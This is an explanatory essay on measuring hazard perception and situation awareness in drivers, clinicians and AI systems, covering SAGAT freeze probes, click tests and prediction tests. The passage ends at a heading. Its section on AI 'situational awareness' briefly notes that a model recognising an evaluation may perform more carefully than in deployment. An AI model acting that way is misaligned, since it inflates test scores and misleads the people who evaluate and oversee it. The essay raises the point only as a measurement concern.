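# Hazard perception in humans and machines: testing whether an AI system noticed a danger

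## Situation awareness, hazards and what it means to notice one

Hazard perception is the skill of detecting a danger early enough to avoid it. Most research on it concerns drivers, and the work goes back to the 1960s. Since November 2002, learner drivers in Britain have had to take a video test of it to get a licence. Researchers in aviation, medicine, mining and the oil industry have studied much the same ability as part of situation awareness, which is the broader skill of knowing what is around you, what it means and what is about to happen. AI systems now do some of these jobs or help with them. A self-driving car must slow down for a child, and a program that describes dashcam footage should mention one. Psychologists have spent decades testing whether people notice dangers in time, but their methods may not carry over to machines.

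The word "notice" is ambiguous when applied to a machine. In *AI Awareness*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) separate awareness from consciousness. They treat awareness as a functional capacity that researchers can measure, and leave the question of experience open. Following this approach, a system notices a danger when information about the danger reaches it and affects what it works out or does, whether or not it feels anything.

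### Hazards and their precursors

A hazard is something in a scene that could lead to harm unless someone acts. Examples from the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads range from a child chasing a ball to a road made slippery by rain. Drivers can't brake for every hazard of this kind, so the British test concerns developing hazards, which have begun to unfold and call for a response such as braking. *Theory test*, the government's page for candidates, explains the difference with a parked car. While the car is parked, it gives an approaching driver no reason to change speed or direction. It becomes a developing hazard when its right-hand indicator starts to flash and it moves away from the kerb, because the driver now has to slow down.

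A fuller official wording divides the event into more stages. The psychologist David Crundall quotes it in *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers* (2016) and identifies three phases: the parked car is a potential hazard, becomes a developing one when it indicates, and becomes an actual one when it pulls out. This wording starts the developing hazard at the first flash of the indicator, while the other mentions the flash and the movement together. The difference hardly matters to a learner, but it matters a good deal to anyone who scores observers by how early they respond. In *The hazard prediction test*, Ventsislavova and Crundall complain that test makers have no clear guidelines for deciding when a hazard begins.

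A precursor is a cue, visible before a hazard develops, from which an observer can predict it. Helman, Weekley and Marino (2025), in *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, a report for the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs Britain's driving tests, say that developing hazards come with warning signs that sufficiently skilled drivers can recognise. Sometimes the precursor is the behaviour of the future hazard itself, such as a car weaving ahead. Sometimes it is only the surroundings, such as a blind bend or a parked truck that hides a pedestrian. In Crundall's experiments, hidden hazards distinguished experienced drivers from novices better than visible ones did. That makes sense, since the novice can see only a place where a hazard might be.

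### Endsley's three levels

The term "situation awareness" comes from military aviation. US Air Force crews reportedly used it after the wars in Korea and Vietnam, and Mica Endsley, whose model of it is still the most popular, formally defined it in 1988. Her model has three levels. Perception (level 1) is detecting the relevant things in one's surroundings and their condition, including where they are and how they are moving. Comprehension (level 2) is combining this information and understanding what it means for one's goals. Projection (level 3) is anticipating what those things will do in the near future. Robotics researchers still use the model unchanged, as in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (2026), which compares displays for people who work alongside robots.

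Endsley also distinguished situation awareness from situation assessment. She described situation awareness as "a state of knowledge", in a passage quoted in Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness*, and used situation assessment for the processes by which someone reaches that state. A tester can sample the state by asking a question at the right moment, but has to follow the processes as they run. Human Factors 101 says that people need not go through the levels of situation awareness in order, though Crundall describes the popular version of the theory as linear. For example, a driver passing a school may expect children first and then look for signs of them.

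### The ball and the van

A car is travelling down a residential street. A van is stopped at the kerb ahead, and a ball rolls out from behind it into the road. No child is in sight.

The hazard here is the child who may be behind the van. The ball and the van are precursors, and the hazard is developing if the child runs out. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) explains that parked vehicles regularly hide people completely from an automated car's sensors, and that a child fits into even a small hidden space. Better eyesight would therefore not help much, and the observer has to infer anything about the child from the ball and the van.

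In this scene, perception means registering a small round object rolling across the lane, a stationary van, and a stretch of pavement hidden by the van. Comprehension means inferring from the rolling ball that somebody was probably playing with it and is probably on the hidden stretch of pavement. Projection means expecting a child to run into the car's path in the next second or two.

Projection can extend more than one step ahead. In Safe Driving for Life's *How to read the road for hidden dangers* (2021), a former driving instructor recalls a ball bouncing across the road in front of a pupil. The instructor said a child would probably follow, and a boy did. The pupil was unfazed. The instructor then warned that the boy would run back, and the pupil was amazed when the boy did.

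After noticing a hazard, a person or a piece of software still has to decide whether to brake for a possible child, and how hard to brake with a lorry close behind, and then the brakes have to work. Gugliotta, Ventsislavova and colleagues studied learner, novice and experienced drivers to find out whether correct prediction leads to an appropriate response. The choice of action can also reveal an earlier mistake. In the DrivingTests.co.nz practice question *You are driving past a line of parked cars*, a ball bounces into the road, and one of the wrong answers is to swerve around it. A driver who did that would have seen the ball but thought the hazard was the ball itself, not the child who might follow it.

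### Four ways of not braking

Suppose instead that the car carries on at the same speed. At least four different things could have happened.

- The driver never saw the ball.
- The driver saw it, and it meant nothing: an object in the road, too small to damage the car.
- The driver understood that someone had been playing behind the van, but did not expect a child to come out.
- The driver did expect a child, and accepted the risk.

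An observer on the pavement can't tell from the car's speed alone which of these failures caused it. The failures also need very different remedies. A better camera might fix the first but wouldn't help with the last, which comes from the driver's attitude to risk.

Some drivers notice a hazard and accept the risk. Ventsislavova and Crundall note that expert drivers may respond late or not at all because they think they can handle the event. Crundall similarly criticizes the button press in the standard driving test because it mixes together how long people take to process the hazard, how dangerous they judge it to be, and how much confirmation they want before pressing.

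Human Factors 101 argues that "loss of situation awareness" explains very little on its own when accident investigators give it as a cause, and its cases support this. At the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005, operators let a tank overfill, and they had no way to see the contents of several tanks at once. On the Deepwater Horizon in 2010, the drilling crew strongly expected a pressure test to succeed and misunderstood the state of the well. The phrase covers both accidents, although the Buncefield operators lacked information and the Deepwater Horizon crew misread the information they had.

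A system can also give the right output without noticing the hazard. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) tested AI models on 40 scenes of hazards at sea, with separate marks for naming the hazard, saying what it implied and proposing a safe action. Some low-scoring answers recommended slowing down or keeping clear, although the model had not identified what to keep clear of. Slowing down is rarely bad advice at sea, so recommending it is poor evidence that the model noticed anything.

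### Sensitivity and threshold

Like the driver who accepts the risk, every observer has to decide how much danger warrants a response. Suppose an observer watches a hundred video clips, fifty dangerous and fifty safe, and must raise an alarm or stay silent after each. An alarm after a dangerous clip is a hit, and silence is a miss. An alarm after a safe clip is a false alarm.

If Anna scores 45 hits and 20 false alarms, and Ben scores 30 hits and 5 false alarms, the standard measure gives them the same sensitivity, meaning that they are equally good at telling dangerous scenes from safe ones. They differ in threshold, the amount of evidence of danger that an observer requires before raising an alarm. Ben's threshold is higher, so he misses more dangers than Anna (20 against 5) but raises fewer false alarms. Counting only the misses would wrongly suggest that he is worse at seeing danger.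 A third observer, Carl, who scores 30 hits like Ben and 20 false alarms like Anna, has lower sensitivity than either of them.

An observer can catch every dangerous clip by raising the alarm at every clip, which is why the British test gives no points to candidates who click continuously. A test of sensitivity therefore needs safe scenes as well as dangerous ones. The right threshold for raising the alarm depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Missing a child is far worse than braking lightly for no reason, but a car that stops abruptly at every parked van will eventually be hit from behind.

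Real groups of drivers may differ as Anna and Ben do. Ventsislavova's *Evaluating Hazard Perception and Prediction Across Different Countries* describes a study in which about 150 Chinese, Spanish and British drivers watched clips from all three countries and clicked when they saw a hazard. The Chinese drivers were slowest and clicked least. A new group of about 150 then saw the same clips cut short and had to predict what would happen next, whether or not they thought it dangerous. The national differences disappeared. Ventsislavova concludes that the Chinese drivers could see what was coming as well as anyone, but had a higher threshold for calling it a hazard. This is plausible, but it relies on comparing two different sets of people. The clicking test also failed to separate experienced drivers from novices in any of the three countries, so it may just have been too insensitive.

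### Models that answer and agents that act

A vision-language model, one of the two kinds of AI system that matter most here, takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Given an image of the street with the van, it can describe the scene, answer questions about it or recommend a speed. Researchers already use such models to extract safety-relevant cues from pictures, though *General Hazard Detection* (2026) objects that the usual approaches aim at general visual understanding and pay too little attention to safety rules. *Robusto-2* (2026) asked people and vision-language models the same questions about driving scenes in Lima and New York, including how hazardous the situation was on a scale from 1 to 10. These ratings raise the problem of thresholds again, because a model that answers 8 where a person answers 4 may have spotted something the person missed, or it may give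 an 8 to any street with a pedestrian in it.

A vision-language model on its own cannot brake. The closest it can come is to mention the danger, ideally when nobody asked about danger. An AI agent can do more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its environment, for example by creating files or using the web, with little or no human oversight. For an agent, a hazard might be a file that turns out, halfway through a routine clean-up, to be the only copy of somebody's records, and the equivalent of braking is to stop before deleting it.

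### The other "situational awareness"

AI researchers also use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) call a model situationally aware if it knows that it is a model and can tell whether it is being tested or deployed. They illustrate this self-knowledge with an amnesiac Brad Pitt, who reads in the newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication but doesn't look for any because he doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt. *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs* tests, among other things, whether a model can recognise which stage of a language model's life a text comes from, such as training, testing or deployment. A model could have this kind of awareness and still fail to notice a hazard in a scene.

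*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warned against confusing this skill with awareness as psychologists understand it, but the warning has had little effect. *AwarenessBench* (2026) groups recognising one's stage of development with understanding causal relations among nearby events. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) defines situational awareness as self-knowledge, then lists a benchmark of perception, comprehension and projection as a test of it. The spelling "situational" doesn't show which sense is meant, since many people use it for Endsley's three levels.

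Researchers disagree about how far models have the self-knowing kind of situation awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the property "weakly implausible", partly because the positive studies could not separate self-knowledge from memorised text. But their evidence stops at systems from mid-2025, which are now old. The dispute matters for hazard testing because a model that recognises a hazard test as a test may look for danger more carefully than it would on the job, which would make its score too high.

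### Four views of how to measure noticing

By 2005 researchers had more than thirty methods for measuring situation awareness, according to a count that Crundall cites. There are four main views about how to measure it. Endsley thinks testers should ask about awareness at each of its three levels, using freeze probes, in which the experimenter stops the task, hides the scene and asks about it. Crundall and other driving researchers would test whether the observer anticipates danger, for instance by cutting the video as the hazard begins and asking what happens next. People who distrust the levels would rather judge performance, such as whether the car slowed when it should have. The fourth view is that answers and actions both leave out too much, so testers must also measure gaze, bodily signals and, in an AI model, the activations inside the network.

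## The case for questioning awareness at three levels

Endsley's view rests on the difference between knowing about a situation and acting well in it. In *Situation Awareness Measurement*, a review of seventeen methods for possible use in military command systems, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues point out that an expert may cope with a poor grasp of what is going on, while a novice may understand everything and still do badly. Judging awareness by results will misjudge both people. If awareness is a state of knowledge, though, testers can examine it as teachers do, by asking questions and marking the answers.

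Such questions could reveal differences among the four drivers who failed to brake for the ball that their speed alone does not show. An examiner could stop each driver just after the ball appears and ask what is in the road, what it suggests, and what will happen next. The first driver would answer none of the questions correctly, the second only the first, the third the first two, and the fourth all three.

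Salmon and colleagues list Endsley's three conditions for a good measure of awareness. It must measure only awareness, detect changes in awareness, and not alter awareness. The last condition is hard to meet by asking questions.

### How SAGAT works

Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) for military pilots in simulators. It uses freeze probes, and most of the work takes place before the simulator session begins.

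The tester begins with a goal-directed task analysis, interviewing experts to find out what goals people have in the job, what they must decide to reach them, and what they need to know for each decision. For example, a driver on a residential street wants to get to the end of it without hitting anyone. She has to decide how fast to pass a van, so she needs to know what is moving, which part of the street the van hides, and who might be there. The analysis includes only information that changes from moment to moment. It leaves out the rules of the road because she could recite them without seeing the street.

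Next, the tester turns these needs into queries with checkable answers, some for each level. "What was in your lane?" tests perception, "Where did it probably come from?" tests comprehension, and "What will enter your lane in the next three seconds?" tests projection. The queries should cover many things besides the hazard, because if they all concern the van, the driver will soon work out where to look.

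Then the simulation runs, and at a moment the driver can't predict, it freezes and the screens go blank so that she can't look up the answer after hearing the question. Moens, Lydon and Cucurachi collect the recommended settings in *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews. The first freeze should come no sooner than three minutes in, and later ones should be three to six minutes apart. Each should last at most two minutes and contain about 10 to 15 queries. Participants should have three to five practice runs first.

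Finally, the tester marks each answer right or wrong, using the simulator's record and the judgement of experts who know the whole situation. The tester should keep the scores for the three levels separate, because a person could score 60% overall by seeing everything but understanding little, or by missing half the scene but reasoning well about the rest, and each problem needs different help.

One objection to SAGAT is that it tests memory, because drivers answer the questions with the screen blank. A driver may see the ball, dismiss it and forget it before the ninth query. Endsley replies in part that the questions come immediately, whereas a questionnaire at the end of a session relies on much older memories. She has also pooled the studies that compared SAGAT scores with working memory, and found no relationship. This is good evidence that the test doesn't simply rank people by their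 working memory, though a driver could still forget something they saw before being asked about it.

People also object that freezes interrupt the task. According to Moens and colleagues, Endsley found 11 studies that checked whether freezes harmed performance or workload, and none found any harm. But the psychologists Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued that a query acts as a reminder, changing what people recall and consider relevant. A driver who has just answered a question about hidden pavement may watch the pavement for the rest of the session without driving any worse. Steady performance therefore doesn't rule out this effect, and Moens and colleagues accept that researchers still need to find out whether freezing a task alters awareness.

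A third problem is that testers cannot freeze events on a real street. Salmon and colleagues describe two ways round this from infantry exercises. In the "St Peter technique", testers question soldiers who have just been "killed", but these may well be the soldiers with the worst awareness. In the "Angel of Death technique", testers pick soldiers at random, declare them dead and question them on the spot. This gives a fairer sample, but removes a soldier from the exercise each time.

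### Leaving the scene in view, or asking for a rating

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed for air traffic controllers, tests awareness without freezing the task or turning off the radar screen. A telephone rings while the controller works, and the time they take to pick it up indicates how busy they are. The caller then asks a question such as which of two aircraft is higher, and the time the controller takes to answer correctly indicates their awareness.

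This design suits jobs in which a competent person knows where to find a fact and has no reason to memorise it. A controller who glances straight at the right label will answer faster than one who has to search for it. But response time also depends on workload, and the controller can put the question off until a quiet moment, so the test misses the busy moments a tester would most like to sample. The question may also prompt the controller to look at something they had been neglecting. Leaving the task running does not make SPAM less disruptive, either. In Endsley's count, 6 of 15 studies found that it harmed performance or added to workload.

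The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) takes much less work to use. After the task, participants rate ten things from 1 to 7, including how complex and unstable the situation was, how good their information was, and how much mental capacity they had to spare. In a shorter version, they rate only the demands on their attention, the supply of attention, and their understanding. The same form works for pilots and nurses, so researchers don't have to write new queries for each.

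Self-ratings are weak evidence of awareness because people who missed something don't know that they missed it. A driver who never saw a ball in the road will remember a quiet street and rate her awareness highly. People also tend to rate themselves by how things turned out, and to forget periods when their awareness was poor. Most studies that compared SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation. Endsley concludes that SART mainly measures confidence and workload. Confidence is also worth measuring, since an overconfident operator won't check. One hybrid, QUASA, asks military commanders true-or-false questions and how sure they are of each answer, so that a tester can compare their confidence with their accuracy.

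### Questions at the bedside

Hospitals have readily adopted SAGAT, and their studies show what the method looks like in practice. In *Measuring situation awareness and team effectiveness in pediatric acute care*, Coolen, Draaisma and Loeffen (2019) tested 24 teams at a Dutch children's hospital. Each team had two nurses, a junior doctor and a consultant, and worked through three simulated emergencies on a computerised mannequin, for 72 runs in all. The simulation stopped after ten minutes, just before the consultant came in, and again at twenty. At each stop, everyone present went into the next room and answered eight multiple-choice questions on a tablet.

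In one perception query, staff had to say whether the child's oxygen saturation was above 95%, between 90% and 95%, or below 90%. In a comprehension query, they had to say whether the main problem was the airway, breathing, circulation or disability (meaning the nervous system). In a projection query, they had to say whether ventilation, fluids, adrenaline or surgery should come first.

The last of these is really a question about what to do, not a projection query, and Endsley's case depends on separating awareness from decisions. A nurse might foresee that the child's blood pressure was about to collapse and still choose the wrong treatment. A better query would have been how the blood pressure would change over the next five minutes if nobody intervened.

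Coolen and colleagues studied shared awareness by counting how often team members gave the same answer. All members agreed on the main problem in 56% of runs, and on the first task in only 28%. Agreement on basic facts such as oxygen saturation was about 45%, although a monitor in the room showed those numbers. Three people can agree and all be wrong, so agreement measures awareness less well than a count of correct answers would.

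One of the three emergencies is a good argument for asking questions. A three-year-old girl, admitted with dehydration, got worse because her bowel had twisted. In 22 of 24 runs, the team did what the scenario required in time, whether or not its members agreed on what was wrong with her. Fluids were the right treatment for a twisted bowel, dehydration or sepsis, so an examiner who checked only that the team gave fluids would have passed people who didn't know her bowel had twisted. Similarly, a ship's AI can recommend slowing down without having identified what lies ahead.

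Alfuraydi and Al-Moteri (2025), in *Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness*, used the method outside the simulator, with 40 nurses in two Saudi emergency departments who were deciding how urgently real patients needed a doctor. Each freeze lasted about 30 seconds and came only when a pause was safe. The researchers cut their initial 35 queries to 27 after a pilot and expert review, and asked six at each freeze: three on perception, two on comprehension and one on projection.

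Some questions were about the patient, such as the current blood pressure. Others were about the room ("Where is the ECG machine located?"), and the observer had moved equipment beforehand to make these worth asking. The researchers tested comprehension by asking nurses for the patient's level on a standard urgency scale. They tested projection by asking which findings threatened the patient, and checked the answers with the doctor in charge.

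About half of the nurses answered correctly about the room (52.5%) and about the patient's readings (50%), while more did so on comprehension (62.5%) and projection (67.5%). This is odd if each level builds on the one below, and it is odder that nurses who did better on the patient's readings tended to do worse on comprehension (a correlation of −0.36). Alfuraydi and Al-Moteri suggest that a nurse busy collecting facts has less attention left for interpreting them. That is possible, but they tested six such correlations on 40 people and only this one was significant, so it could easily be chance. The queries may also have differed in difficulty, since a nurse can see that a grey, sweating patient is in danger without remembering the exact blood pressure.

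Only four of the 40 nurses got all four parts right. The separate pass rates would predict between four and five perfect scores if the parts were independent. Alfuraydi and Al-Moteri find the result particularly worrying, and contrast this 10% with the 64.6% who showed full awareness in an earlier simulation study. But that study asked different questions, and SAGAT scores have no fixed unit, so we can't conclude from these percentages that one group of staff was less aware.

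Half of the nurses said they were very or extremely confident that they were attending to the right cues, but Alfuraydi and Al-Moteri also found no link between confidence and correct answers at any level. With only 40 nurses, they could have missed a weak link, but the result is what we would expect from Endsley's criticism of self-rating.

A harder test of the method is whether it detects an improvement when there ought to be one. Jonsson, Brulin and colleagues (2021), in *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?*, ran a randomised trial with 20 intensive-care teams in northern Sweden. Eleven teams had two hours of teaching about situation awareness, half online and half in discussion, and nine did not. All the teams treated a simulated patient with lung disease and then one with septic shock. At each freeze, the experimenters switched off the patient monitor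 and handed out a questionnaire.

Observers who didn't know which teams had been taught rated the teams' leadership on a scale from 0 to 4. The rating rose from 2.67 to 3.17 in the taught teams and barely changed in the others, and task management improved too. On SAGAT, the taught teams' scores rose from 45% to 55% correct and the others' from 48% to 49%. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062).

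The teaching may have made people better leaders without making them more aware, or awareness may have improved but 20 teams were too few to show it. Jonsson and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, but the trial can't show which is right. It also combined the answers from all three levels into a single score, contrary to Endsley's advice, so even a clear gain would have left open whether the teams were seeing more or reasoning better.

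### Is SAGAT reliable and valid?

A reliable measure gives the same result when nothing has changed, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. Two recent reviews assessed measures of situation awareness on both counts. In *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, Ghaderi, Esmaeili and colleagues (2023) examined 25 studies of 15 instruments, including SAGAT. They rated all 15 as promising but in need of more testing, and recommended none as the most suitable. Moens and colleagues covered 14 reviews and 38 tools from many fields, drawing on at least 477 original studies, and recommended SAGAT as the best current practice. These conclusions are compatible because the best tool available may still not be very good.

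Ghaderi and colleagues had meant to combine the evidence on each instrument, but every SAGAT study used its own queries, so they had to grade the studies one at a time. They found high-quality evidence that the queries were relevant in a study of nurse anaesthetists, but very poor evidence in one on trauma surgery. SAGAT is in effect a method for making tests, and evidence that one test works doesn't carry over to the next. The same applies to queries written for a driving model.

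The evidence on reliability is thin. Salmon and colleagues cite very high retest correlations, between 0.92 and 0.99, but these come from only four fighter pilots. Medical studies usually report Cronbach's alpha instead, which measures how far people who do well on one question also do well on the others. The usual minimum is 0.7. Alpha was 0.76 in the trauma study and 0.64 in a study of nursing students, and it ranged from 0.37 to 0.72 in another group of nursing students. A low alpha isn't necessarily a problem, because a driver can see the ball and miss the cyclist. But if answers about the same moment are barely related, it makes little sense to call their total "awareness".

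SAGAT's validity has far more support. Endsley collected 152 studies in which researchers expected awareness to differ, for instance between two cockpit displays, and SAGAT detected the difference in 85.5% of them. Its detection rate was 94% in the 64 studies that followed her procedure properly. The detection rate for SPAM was 64%.

These numbers are impressive, but they come from the inventor of one of the methods. That is less of a concern because many different teams did the original studies. The count also depends on every expected difference being real, and researchers who find nothing are less likely to publish. Moens and colleagues add that published queries may be better than the ones people write for everyday use. They also note that researchers often validate other tools by comparing them with SAGAT, which favours SAGAT and the three-level model behind it. Researchers can apparently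 use SAGAT to distinguish good displays from bad ones. It is harder to say whether they can use it to establish what a particular driver knew at a given moment, which is what a tester would want to establish about a machine.

### A freeze probe for a machine

Some researchers now want this kind of access to AI systems. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that when an AI agent works alongside a person, its awareness "can no longer remain a black box". They say a bad output from an older system was a fair sign that something had gone wrong inside. But an agent that writes fluently and changes its plans as it goes can produce sensible-looking work from a mistaken picture of the task.

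They would therefore inspect each level separately. For perception, they would check which cues the system took in and how much weight it gave them. For comprehension, they would check how it divided up the task and how it represents what its human partner wants. For projection, they would check how far ahead it predicts, how many possible futures it considers and how often it revises them. Their paper is a commentary with no experiments, and much of the access they call for depends on tools for reading a model's internals.

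Lou and colleagues mainly want to compare the machine's understanding of a situation with the human's, especially their predictions of what happens next. This isn't enough for safety, because the driver and the car can both miss a child standing behind a van. A freeze probe compares the answers with what is actually on the street, and it needs only a model that can answer questions.

Suppose a vision-language model watches dashcam video and recommends a speed. The tester plays the scene with the ball and the van, stops the video half a second after the ball appears, and asks a question at each level. The tester needs to word the questions carefully, because a careless question gives the model the information it is meant to test for.

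| Level | Query | Correct answer | Wording that gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is in the lane ahead? | A ball, rolling across | Is there a ball in the road? |
| Comprehension | What does the scene suggest about the parts of the street you cannot see? | Someone, probably a child, is behind the van | Could a child be behind the van? |
| Projection | What is most likely to enter the lane in the next three seconds? | A child, following the ball | Might a child run out? |

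Hiding the scene is harder with a vision-language model than with a person. A person who faces a blank screen has only what they took in before the freeze, but a model usually still has the video frames in its input when the question arrives, and it processes them again in light of the question. This makes the test more like SPAM, where the radar screen stays on. A correct answer shows that the model can find the ball when asked, but not that the ball influenced the speed the model had recommended a moment earlier.

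The tester can delete the frames and leave only what the model has written so far, such as a running description of the drive. But a model that registered the ball without writing it down will then fail, so the old objection about memory applies even more strongly. Some systems carry a compressed summary of the past from one frame to the next, so the tester can cut the video and question the model with only that summary available. This is probably the closest match to Endsley's blank screen. For other models, it makes sense to run the test both with and without the frames. If the model answers correctly only with them, the frames contained enough information to detect the ball, but the model hadn't passed it on in a form it could use later.

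SPAM's response-time measure is of little use for AI models, because how quickly a model replies depends on the hardware and the length of the answer as much as on what it has inferred about the street.

In other respects a machine is a better subject than a pilot. The tester can save the model's state at the freeze, make a copy for each query, and ask each copy only one question. The copy that answers the projection query then can't use a hint from the comprehension query that the hidden part of the street matters. The copies also don't get tired or start to guess what the test is about. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the tester can put the same query to a hundred fresh copies and report, for example, that 70 of them expected a child. The tester should then ask the same queries about the paired scene with no ball, to check whether the model expects a child behind every parked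 van.

The biggest advantage of copying a model is that one copy can continue the task without being questioned. A human driver who stops to answer is the same driver whose behaviour the tester wants to observe, so Sarter and Woods could always object that the questions had changed her. The tester can question some copies of a model and observe another, so the wording of a query can still prompt the copy that receives it but can't affect the one that drives.

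An AI agent needs slightly more preparation because the tester also has to copy its surroundings. For the agent that is about to delete the only copy of somebody's records, the tester saves the whole computer just before the command runs and starts four identical machines from that copy. On three of them, the tester asks the agent a different question: what is in the folder, whether those files exist anywhere else, or what will be missing after the clean-up. On the fourth, the agent continues without interruption, and the tester sees whether the records survive.

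## The case for testing whether danger is anticipated

At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 13 metres every second. If its driver starts to brake when the ball rolls out from behind the van, instead of a second later when the child follows, she has 13 more metres in which to stop. Mark Horswill, David Crundall and other driving researchers think testers should measure this head start. They use video to test whether a driver expects the child, which interests them more than whether she can list everything in the street.

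Endsley calls expecting the child "projection", and Crundall adapted one of his methods from hers. But he says that he didn't design his experiments to support her model and that they don't depend on it. A driver passes his test by predicting the child, regardless of how the driver made the prediction. Crundall thinks prediction deserves its own test because it probably comes first. Experienced drivers find a hazard quickly because they use earlier clues to decide where to look, and they judge how dangerous it is and choose a response only after finding it.

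### From model cars to the licensing test

*The development of hazard perception testing* (Grayson and Sexton, 2002), a report for the British government, traces the idea to an experiment with model cars. In 1969, Currie measured how quickly people identified potential collisions. Those who had been in accidents were slower than those who had not, although their simple reactions were just as fast. In 1974, Pelz and Krupat used film of real roads and found that students with good driving records detected danger sooner than students with accidents or violations.

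These results pointed to a skill separate from quick reflexes. Test makers have to distinguish the two. Reactions slow with age, while hazard perception should improve with years of driving, so a test that mainly rewarded fast reactions would favour teenagers over more experienced drivers.

The British government became interested in testing hazard perception because new drivers have so many accidents. Research in the 1990s found that, over young drivers' first three years on the road, experience reduced their accident risk about four times as much as age did. Instructors might be able to teach some of what drivers learn from experience, and learners practise whatever is in the licensing test.

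The laboratory tests of the time were not ready for public use. One had only a single version, with more than 800 words of instructions. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) therefore wrote 96 road scenes, had a film company shoot them, and tried out the best on learners and new drivers. One clip kept after the trials is listed as "Ball from children". The government had planned to include such clips in the 1996 theory test, but that became a paper exam, so learners did not take the video test until 2002. In 2015 the government began to replace the films with computer-generated copies.

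### How the click test works

According to the government's page *Hazard perception test*, candidates watch 14 clips of everyday roads and click when they see a developing hazard. Thirteen clips contain one developing hazard and the other contains two. Each of the 15 hazards is worth up to five points, so the maximum score is 75.

A click earns points only if it falls within a scoring window, which starts when a skilled driver could first predict the hazard and ends when the hazard is obvious. According to Grayson and Sexton, the NFER researchers set the original windows by recording every press to the nearest 40 milliseconds and grouping the presses into one-second intervals. They then looked for clusters of intervals in which more than half of the viewers had pressed. They chose a starting point from these times and from the video itself, then divided the window into five equal bands worth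 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Some windows lasted one second and others seven. The researchers preferred these bands to adding up response times, which would have given slow-developing hazards more weight than sudden ones.

Helman and colleagues describe a clip in which an emergency vehicle approaches a narrow bridge from the other side. The window opens when the blue lights and the bridge are just visible, and closes when the vehicle has reached the bridge and is plainly not going to give way. If the window opens 30 seconds into the clip and lasts four seconds, each band is 0.8 seconds long. A candidate who clicks at 30.5 seconds gets five points, a click at 31.9 seconds gets three, and a click at 33.9 seconds gets one. A click at 34.1 seconds is too late and scores nothing.

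A click at 29.8 seconds also scores nothing. Clicks outside the window carry no penalty, and only the first click inside it counts, so a candidate who clicks at 29.8 seconds and again at 30.4 still gets all five points.

People can exploit this leniency by pressing often. The NFER researchers therefore allowed at most eight presses in a clip with one hazard and 15 in a clip with more, and gave zero to anyone who exceeded the limit. A limit like this is weak on its own, because eight clicks spread evenly over a one-minute clip come 7.5 seconds apart. They have a better than even chance of hitting a four-second window and will nearly always hit a seven-second one. Today's software also looks for patterns of frequent clicking, such as a steady rhythm.

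A more basic weakness is that a click does not show what the viewer responded to. A learner who never noticed the blue lights could click because of a cyclist by the bridge and still get five points. Some researchers have viewers touch the hazard on the screen, but the scores then partly reflect how well people aim. Crundall points out that aiming takes time, and that small targets take longer to hit than large ones.

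The window can also penalise excellent drivers. Ventsislavova and Crundall note that such a driver may notice a very subtle clue and click just before the window opens, which counts as a miss. This matters more for machines, because the NFER researchers built the windows around the moments when most of their human viewers pressed. A system that regularly detected danger a second before people did could score zero.

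### Does the click test separate good drivers from bad ones?

Crashes are too rare for researchers to check every new clip against them, so they usually check whether experienced drivers outscore novices. The click test has given mixed results. Experienced drivers did better on three of the NFER's four tests, but inexperienced drivers scored slightly higher on the fourth (53.2 against 51.8). Grayson and Sexton found no obvious explanation, and some of the clips in that test had worked well in the others.

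Nobody checked the computer-generated clips in this way until 2025, ten years after they were introduced. Helman and colleagues then showed 16 of them, containing 18 hazards, to 73 learners and 105 drivers who had held a licence for at least ten years. The researchers scored each response to a hazard out of 100 by how much of the window was left at the first click. The experienced drivers averaged 55.6 and the learners 48.3.

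This difference is statistically reliable but small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the experienced driver would have the higher score only about 60% of the time. The two groups clicked within the window almost equally often (86% and 84% of the time), so the experienced drivers scored higher mostly because they clicked earlier. A tester who recorded only whether people responded would have missed this advantage.

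Learners did better on two of the 18 hazards. The clip for one of these hazards contained several unusual things at once, and Helman and colleagues speculate that learners recognised the combination from their practice materials. If so, the learners had learned what a test clip looks like, which would help them much less on a real road.

### Cutting to black

In the hazard prediction test, the clip cuts to a black screen just as the hazard begins, and the viewer says what would have happened next. The answer isn't timed, and the viewer doesn't have to decide whether the event is dangerous enough for a click. Her answer also shows what she expected to happen. A viewer who says "a child will run out from behind the van" gets full marks and one who says "the cyclist will turn right" gets none, although both might have clicked at the same moment.

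The method is a simplified version of Endsley's SAGAT. Crundall argues that the usual objections to SAGAT have less force here, because the interruption comes when a short clip was about to end anyway, and a viewer is unlikely to forget within half a second that they were expecting a child to appear. But the black screen hints that something was about to happen. To discourage guessing, Crundall mixed in clips without a hazard, and in one experiment he ended these at suspicious moments, such as when a car was waiting to pull out of a side road but never did.

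To test whether drivers anticipate a hazard, the screen must go black when the clip stops, rather than freeze on the last frame. Jackson, Chapman and Crundall (2009), in *What happens next?*, showed novice and experienced drivers clips that stopped just before a hazard. The screen then either went black or kept showing the last image while the drivers answered. Experienced drivers predicted more hazards than novices when the screen went black. Novices did significantly better with the image still visible than with a black screen.

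Ventsislavova and Crundall explain that a paused image gives novices an unrealistic amount of time to search for clues. Novices can apparently work out what a clue means once they find it, but on the road they don't have time to search. Cutting to a black screen reveals the difference in skill between novice and experienced drivers because they can use only what they were looking at before the cut.

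### Where to cut, and what to show

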